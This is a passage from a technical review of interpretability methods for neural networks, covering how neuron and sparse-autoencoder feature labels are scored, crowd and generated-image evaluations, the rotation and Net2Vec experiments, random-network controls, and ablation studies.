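Accuracy hardly changes because it counts all the images, and for at least 49,900 of them the unit is inactive and the label doesn't fit. Both versions of AUC have a similar problem in one direction. If the unit were active on half of the images, the same changes would lower these scores a lot. Units often respond to rare things, and sparse autoencoders are trained so that each feature is rarely active, so a function that works only for common concepts is of little use for checking their labels.

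The real units gave similar results. The table shows how often the score fell for some of the 18 functions.

| Function | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC as INVERT calculates it | 52.8% | 100% |
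| difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the functions in the first five rows pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall over all possible cut-offs for when a label counts as fitting. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an F1 of only 0.077.

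Recall fails the extra-labels test for every unit, because adding labels can never lower the share of active images that fit. INVERT's AUC has the opposite problem and tends to favour labels that are too narrow. This is probably why the concept with the highest AUC usually has few images, and why Bykov and colleagues required each formula to cover a minimum share of images. The result for WPMI, which CLIP-Dissect uses in a modified form to choose its labels, depends on its settings.

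The tests alter labels at random, but real mistakes usually aren't random. A label that is too broad would be "animal" instead of "dog", whereas the extra-labels test adds random photographs to "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated that test with real superclasses and got nearly the same results. They consider the tests a minimum requirement, since a function that fails is unreliable on its own, but one that passes isn't necessarily good.

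One test of which functions work best uses units with a known concept, such as output units. It scores every unit with every concept on a list and measures how reliably the correct pairs score higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1, and random guessing gets about 0.

| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| correlation | 0.88 |
| cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
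| precision | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 0.80 |
| INVERT's AUC | 0.76 |
| recall | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation (uses only the order of the values) | 0.09 |

Correlation performs best. Cosine similarity is nearly as good here, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, and correlation doesn't. The five functions that pass both tests have the five highest scores, although precision, which fails the missing-labels test, is just behind F1 and IoU. Correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC probably lead because they use differences in how strongly a unit activates, whereas F1, IoU and precision only distinguish active from inactive. The ranking comes mostly from output units, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on it too much for hidden units.

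### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation requires a concept value for every image in the probe set, and collecting these from people is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 per label.

The ratings would also be too noisy. Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 50 of the 50,000 images show lizards, one worker who judged them all would correctly identify about 44 of those and mistake about 6,500 other images for lizards.

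Rating a random sample of the images instead would not work for rare concepts, because 90 random images would usually contain no lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They picked images more often if the unit was strongly active on them and if SigLIP, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does, matched them with the label. They then divided each image's weight by how much more likely it was to be picked than in a random sample, so that the estimate still refers to the whole probe set. This method needs about 30 times fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

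To deal with the wrong answers, they combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both say that an image shows it. With an error rate of 13%, the probability that they are right is

0.01 · 0.87² / (0.01 · 0.87² + 0.99 · 0.13²) = 0.31.

A majority vote would count the image as definitely showing a lizard. Starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 1% gave the most accurate results and needed about a fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining ratings. The study of 1,000 unit-label pairs cost $720. The researchers estimate that it would have cost $108,000 without these improvements.

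One study compared five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One of the methods, MAIA, is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit before describing it.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

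All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation, although rating errors also lower the correlations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations leads because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to describe the unit's full activation range. It also uses SigLIP to find its labels, which could give it an advantage because the study uses SigLIP to choose and interpret the ratings. But it still led in both networks when the ratings were combined without SigLIP's estimates.

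Describe-and-Dissect comes last here, although crowd workers who saw only the top images had preferred its labels to CLIP-Dissect's by more than two to one. Its labels are often detailed, and a detailed label can fit the ten strongest images but miss most of the others that activate the neuron. However, Oikarinen and colleagues tested a modified version of the method, replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The gap between Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect comes mostly from the vision transformer, and the two scored about the same on the ResNet-50.

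### Generating pictures from the label

CoSy, the method of Kopf and colleagues, needs no human raters. It has three steps:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model, which generates a set of pictures of it.
2. Run these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Compare the two groups. The AUC, the measure that INVERT uses, is here the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph. The mean activation difference, or MAD, is the difference between the two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

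Prompts for a close-up gave the most realistic objects, while "a photo of" worked better for scenes. Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output units of four ImageNet networks. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped a lot. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen class names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. Scores for the random names had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, so a score of 0.65 for a single label is weak evidence that it is right.

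The main comparison used 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

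INVERT has the highest AUC in most networks, but Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours it because it also chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD in all four convolutional networks. In a ResNet-18, all methods scored lower in early layers than in late ones, and MILAN and FALCON stayed close to chance throughout. Some of MILAN's labels are too vague to turn into images, which lowers its scores.

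Oikarinen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. CoSy's concept vector counts the generated pictures as 1 and all the control photographs as 0. But if the label is "submarine" and the control set is ImageNet's validation set, some of the control photographs show real submarines, and the vector wrongly counts them as 0. AUC and MAD suit such a vector because these missing positives hardly affect them, but for the same reason they can't detect a label that is too narrow.

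Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and a method labels it "dalmatian". About 12% of the control photographs show dogs, since 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A generated picture of a dalmatian produces a higher activation than all of the photographs without dogs and, on average, half of the photographs with dogs, so the AUC is about 0.94. Pictures generated for the correct label, "dog", get the same AUC. The label "animal" would score lower, because many of its pictures would show cats or birds.

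Rating the top images, by contrast, fails to catch labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining generated pictures, to test precision, with crowd ratings, to test recall. Another option is to have a model score how well the label fits every image, including the control photographs.

### High scores for wrong descriptions in language models

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions by correlation, which passes both tests when calculated on all inputs or a random sample of them. But they used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues call this top-and-random sampling, and when they tested it with 25 inputs of each kind, the score fell in the extra-labels test for only 60% of the real units and 44% of the simulated ones. Half of the sample consists of strong activations, so the score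 behaves more like recall. Importance sampling also oversamples strong activations, but it corrects for this afterwards.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but that GPT-4 describes as responding to "2000" and "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So the description will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

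To see whether this happens in practice, they tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To measure recall, they searched a large text collection for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the rest.

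GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Descriptions that belonged to other neurons had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contain real information, but they also have many errors. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" stayed inactive in a sentence about Thursday and activated in one about Philadelphia. The correlation between a description's F1 and its original score was −0.1. All 300 descriptions had high original scores, which leaves little room for a correlation, but the score still can't identify the reliable descriptions among them.

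Part of the low recall comes from the strict test Huang and colleagues used. They counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. A description therefore loses recall when the neuron responds weakly to unrelated words, even though it was never meant to cover those responses. The strict test doesn't explain the precision of 0.64, because counting every activation above zero makes high precision easier to reach. On average, about a third of the words that fit a description did not activate the neuron at all.

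### Scores in 2026

The score for a sparse-autoencoder feature's description can also depend on how the description is worded. Van der Ben and colleagues later reworded descriptions without changing their meaning and scored them again. Simulation scores barely changed, but fuzzing scores depended heavily on the phrasing, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus. The researchers advise against using fuzzing as the only measure.

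Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can get a high fuzzing score without using the description. Chen tested it on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions and their scores. Neuronpedia's activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and 91% have their strongest activation on the middle token. The rule answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts, is 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts are placed at random, the rule scores 0.880, and its lead is no longer statistically significant.

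The data of Bills and colleagues have a similar problem, because OpenAI's published files list each neuron's most activating excerpts first. Chen tested a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, so its result is somewhat inflated, but it still shows how much of a top-and-random score can come from just separating the top excerpts from the random ones.

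None of this proves that the language models took such shortcuts. In the few stored cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. Chen also built excerpts from ordinary text cut at random points, so the middle token was no longer a clue. On these excerpts, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the real descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given descriptions of other features. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score a rule can reach without the description.

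Recent papers still use small balanced samples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each description on four text passages that activate the feature and four that do not, and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If a description wrongly fits 2% of the inactive passages, a random sample of four would include one of those passages only about 8% of the time. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tests features from a system for searching medical texts. Five medical experts read the descriptions and predicted whether each of 30 passages, half of them activating, would activate the feature. Their combined predictions were right for 27 passages, and the three errors were all activating passages that they had judged inactive. The features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

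*From Input to Output* (2026) replaces random inactive examples with near misses. A language model reads the description and writes prompts that should activate the feature, and others on closely related subjects that should not. The score combines the share of the first group that activate the feature with the share of the second group that do not. If a feature responds to all dogs but has the description "dalmatians", the near misses would probably include poodles. The poodle prompts would activate the feature and lower the score, whereas CoSy's control photographs would not reveal the mistake. Near misses are less useful for a feature that responds to unrelated things. For the feature that Llama described as the concept of a buffer, a language model would probably write near misses about walls or cushions, not "Buffy".

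## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to label

Every test of a label starts from a unit that someone has already picked. In the vision methods this is nearly always a single neuron, which may not be the best choice. At each image position, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer produces 256 numbers, one per unit. Together they give a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A researcher can also pick any other direction in this space and measure how far the point lies along it by taking a weighted sum of the 256 numbers. This sum has an activation map and top-activating images, as a unit does, so Network Dissection can label it too.

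Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses about why single units so often match concepts:

1. Most directions in the space match some concept. The network's own axes are then nothing special, and labels for single units reveal little about how the network is organized.
2. Directions that match concepts are rare, and units match concepts because training lines the two up.

The first hypothesis was the default view at the time. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found that random weighted sums of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves, judging by the images that most activated each unit or sum.

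### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues tested the hypotheses on the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, a 256 by 256 matrix that turns the activation space without stretching it, and replaced the layer's activations f(x) with Qf(x) at every position. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude.

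The rotation loses no information, because undoing it and then applying the rest of the network gives exactly the same outputs as before. Under the first hypothesis, the rotated units should match about as many concepts as the original ones, though perhaps different concepts. Under the second, they should match far fewer.

In an invented layer with two units, one unit responds to dogs and the other to cars. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes, each of which combines the dog and car responses.

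| Image region | Dog unit | Car unit | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rotated unit responds equally to dogs and cars, so no single label fits it well. With 256 units, each rotated unit mixes far more things.

The rotated AlexNet layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, which contradicts the first hypothesis. Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeats the full rotation ten times each for an AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network lost more because it started with more.

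*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tests whether a network can learn from rotated activations. The researchers froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the network does not need interpretable units to classify scenes.

Random directions can look meaningful to someone who sees only their top images, which helps explain the 2013 finding. For example, the top images of one rotated unit consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original head unit.

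Bau and colleagues also used the result to explain why batch normalization reduced the number of detectors. They suspect that rescaling the activations in each layer makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

### What the rotation does not show

The experiment shows that AlexNet's units match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do, so labels for single units are not arbitrary. But a unit that responds to both horses and dogs can still be labeled a dog detector, so the experiment does not show that each unit responds to only one concept.

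Random directions are also a weak baseline. A direction that combines five or ten well-chosen units might match a concept better than any single unit, but almost all random directions mix all 256. Bau and colleagues had partly expected this, since earlier studies had found that a concept often corresponds to several units together. Network Dissection scores one unit at a time, so it cannot find such groups.

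Another control keeps the same axes but uses an untrained network. Both Network Dissection papers list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but neither discusses how many detectors it had or which labels it got. The closest evidence is that object and part detectors appeared late in training, although one unit already detected snowy mountains after 2,446 steps. This suggests that the architecture alone does not produce many object detectors. Neurons in an untrained network can still get labels, but the labels La Rosa and colleagues found were default formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey".

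### Combining filters with Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for the better directions that random rotations would miss. They start from a simple count. A layer usually has far fewer filters than a network needs concepts to interpret a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several filters. Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for a concept. Net2Vec starts with a concept and looks for the combination of filters that fits it best:

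1. Mark the positions where each filter k exceeds its Network Dissection threshold T_k.
2. Learn a weight w_k for every filter in the layer from Broden images that contain the concept. The combined mask is

 M(x) = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k] ),

 where the bracket is 1 if the filter is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if M(x) is above one half.
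3. Calculate the mask's IoU with the concept on images held back from training, and compare it with the IoU of the best single filter.

Fong and Vedaldi learned a weighted combination of filters to segment each of the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. A single filter is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. In a second task, which covered 1,189 concepts, they used the combination only to predict whether an image contains the concept, based on each filter's average activation without a threshold.

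The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| detecting it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of filters often did much better than the best single filter, even for colours, where they did up to four times as well. Across several architectures, combinations improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones, which suggests that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. Most of the concepts for which combinations did worse had very few training images or covered less than 1% of the image. On the detection task in conv5, 103 of the 133 such concepts had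 at most 20 positive examples.

Most concepts did not need the whole layer. For outlining in conv5, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detection, performance levelled off by 50 filters for most categories, and scenes needed only about 15.

Judging by these numbers, objects seem to depend on a small group of filters, so neither hypothesis fits exactly. A concept would normally be spread over all 256 filters if the axes were arbitrary, and one filter would be enough if each concept had its own unit. Dependence on a small group is consistent with the loss of detectors under rotation.

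Filters are also shared between concepts. One conv5 filter responds to the torsos of grazing animals and contributes to "sheep", "cow" and "horse". In conv1, about 15% of the filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing is unavoidable there, because there are 682 concepts, or 10.7 per filter on average, but they were distributed unevenly. In the deeper layers, many filters were never the best for any concept.

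Fong and Vedaldi also scored each image separately, which Network Dissection does not do. The best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of 0 on many pictures of dogs, because none of its activations there reached the threshold. The combined masks still made sense on many of the images where they scored worst.

Net2Vec calculates IoU only on images that contain the concept, so a combination of filters is not penalized for responding to other things in images without it. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Network Dissection's. The detection task also cannot show whether the original axes are special, because any weighted sum of activations along them can be written as a weighted sum of activations along rotated axes, and only the number of filters needed depends on the choice of axes.

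A larger problem for labelling is that the researcher has to name the concept first. Net2Vec can find the direction for "dog", but it does not reveal directions in use that nobody has thought to look for. It did find that for 82% of the concepts in conv5, filters with a higher IoU also tended to get a larger weight in the combination, so a unit's label is some guide to what it contributes.

Comparing the directions for different concepts may show how the network relates them. In conv5, the direction for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" (a cosine similarity of 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Adding and subtracting directions gave weaker results. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", but with a cosine similarity of only 0.17.

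### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why single units are often polysemantic. It holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. A layer's activations are x = Σ a_j f_j, where f_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its strength, which is zero for almost all features on any given input. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cats, cars and trees. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (0.71, 0.71) for cats, (−0.97, 0.26) for cars and (0.26, −0.97) for trees. The first unit is positive for both cats and trees, and the second for both cats and cars. If only a car is present, measuring along the car direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If a car and a tree appear together, the car and tree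 measurements are both only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without anyone naming the concepts first. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, trained on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns x into a long list z of mostly zero values, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training minimizes

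‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. Other versions simply keep a fixed number of the largest latents. A layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 values, and a typical autoencoder for it has 73,728 latents. Researchers then treat each latent as a unit and have a language model describe it, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. The unit changes, but the labelling procedure stays much the same.

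The vision methods could label such latents too, since CLIP-Dissect, for example, needs only one activation per image. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared published autoencoders for four layers of CLIP's image encoder with copies that had random weights, but did not label the latents. For rarely active latents, they displayed ImageNet photographs from four points of the activation range, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer single concept than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye, without scores, so it is much weaker evidence than the detector counts in the rotation experiment.

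### Descriptions of untrained transformers

The question of the untrained network came up again with language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and token embeddings.

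| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | trained |
| randomized, embeddings kept | random | trained |
| fully randomized | random | random |
| step 0 | the model's actual starting weights | the model's actual starting embeddings |
| control | trained | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

The random weights in the second and third versions had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random. Llama 3.1 70B described them and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test that uses marked words.

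Scores were similar for the trained model and the three random versions in many settings, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text or varying their size gave similar results. Descriptions for even a very small autoencoder, which reconstructed the activations badly, scored about as well as those for a normal one.

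The latents' top excerpts suggest why. One latent from a model at step 0 was active on the word "papers" in excerpts about abrasive papers, essays and a driver's documents, and Llama correctly described it as responding to that word. The model was untrained, but the same token always enters it as the same vector, and random layers apparently preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find it. The control removes the pattern by giving the token a different vector each time it appears.

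A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent is active, but not that the network learned the feature, which may already be present in the input. Text probably makes this especially easy, since every token is already a separate item that often has its own meaning. An untrained image network receives only pixels, which don't mark out a dog as a separate item. Heap and colleagues did not test image networks, so their result does not directly undermine the labels of the vision methods.

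To find a difference that the scores miss, they measured the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and higher the more widely it is spread. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if deeper layers represented more abstract features. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still got accurate descriptions. A latent in layer 8 of the trained version responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. A latent in layer 20 of a fully randomized model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Llama described this latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something,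 which is plausible but wrong.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They first published the paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title limits the claim to the metrics. They also cite two earlier results in which trained and random models differed. Automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare in the way that words are.

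### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, keeping the trained language model but making parts of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions for the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

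Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores do not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines which inputs activate a latent and therefore what the description is about. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. On this evidence, the description scores depend on what the autoencoder has learned, but hardly on whether its directions are accurate.

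Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right directions by training four kinds on artificial activations. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

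The artificial data are more crowded than a real model, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with about 160 in 2,304 for the Gemma autoencoders. Recovery rates in real models could therefore be higher, but nobody can measure them directly because the true features are unknown. If autoencoders do miss rare features in real models, even a complete set of high-scoring labels would leave out much of what the model represents.

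## Whether a label says what the neuron does

The labels described so far concern what makes a unit respond. They leave open what the rest of the network does with the response.

In an invented example, three networks classify photographs by scene, and each has a unit that activates on snow. For each class, the next layer multiplies the unit's activation by a weight and adds the result to that class's score.

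| Network | Weight for "ski resort" | Weight for "beach" | What the unit contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | evidence for ski resorts |
| B | 0 | −2 | evidence against beaches |
| C | 0 | 0 | nothing |

"Snow" is the right label for the unit in all three networks, but removing the unit would affect their scores on snowy photographs differently. The score for "ski resort" would fall in A, the score for "beach" would rise in B, and nothing would change in C. IoU, correlation and crowd ratings cannot distinguish these cases because they compare the label only with the unit's activations, which are identical in all three.

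To find out what a unit does, researchers change its activation and observe the output. The simplest change is ablation, which holds the unit at a fixed value, usually zero, for every input. A large loss of accuracy shows that the network depends on the unit.

### The dispute over ablation

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured each unit's selectivity for the class that activates it most, using nearly the same formula as CCMAS, the measure that Gale and colleagues criticized. Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its errors, changed on test images.

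| Network | Images | Relation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | correlation of 0.095 |
| 11-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | correlation of −0.428 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | selective units no more important than others |

In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective units tended to be less important. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that study highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that responds to wheels could be labeled accurately and still have low class selectivity, since wheels appear in many classes.

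In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop Network Dissection, repeated the test on an AlexNet and a ResNet-18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places. They measured the fall in accuracy both overall, as Morcos and colleagues had done with loss, and for each class separately.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50%. Removing any single unit in that layer reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%, but removing more than half of them, one at a time, reduced accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

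Overall accuracy changes so little because it is the average over 365 classes. If one class loses 50 percentage points and the others stay the same, the average falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

The largest of 365 accuracy drops for each unit will partly reflect noise, since each class has only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the same test on random directions, using the kind of rotation that Bau and colleagues had applied to AlexNet. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class less than removing a unit did. Removing the five units whose removal hurt a class most lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

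The two studies' measurements agree. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. Both results follow partly from how the effects are measured. Removing a unit that serves one class can't change an average over hundreds of classes much, and removing a unit that is active mainly on one class can hardly reduce accuracy on any other.

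Averaging accuracy over classes explains less about the networks with ten classes. If removing a unit from the CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which should be easy to detect. Zhou and colleagues did not test such networks, so their results do not explain the absence of a relation in the later layers of those networks.

Redundancy may also explain why removing a selective unit can do little damage, since the network can lose any one of several units that respond to the same thing. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, generated an image to activate each unit strongly and counted how many other units in the layer responded even more strongly. In a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more such substitutes than other units, especially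 in early layers, but there was no such relation in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also gives redundancy as a reason why ablating single units can mislead, and cites a study in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity helps.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos later avoided ablation by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need to learn selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. This shows that a network can work without selective units, but a network that has them may still use them. Finding out what the bed unit does in a particular AlexNet still requires testing that AlexNet.

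The most relevant result for labels in this dispute comes from Zhou and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would drop most if a unit were removed, using only the unit's IoU with each of Network Dissection's concepts. They trained it on three copies of the scene AlexNet and tested it on two others with different random starting weights. It was right for 38.7% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Predictions from class selectivity were right for 38.1%, a difference of three units out of 512. What activates a unit is therefore a fair guide to what the unit does, at least in the last convolutional layer. But the classifier used about 1,200 IoU scores per unit, while a label gives only the name of the highest-scoring concept.

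### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on the VGG-16 they had labelled with the 2020 version of Network Dissection, which uses a segmentation model instead of hand-labelled images. They measured how accurately the network distinguished each scene class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on different images.

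| Units removed | Distinguishing ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can recognize ski resorts almost as well with 20 units as with 512, and hardly at all without those 20. Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left 53.0% accuracy for that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

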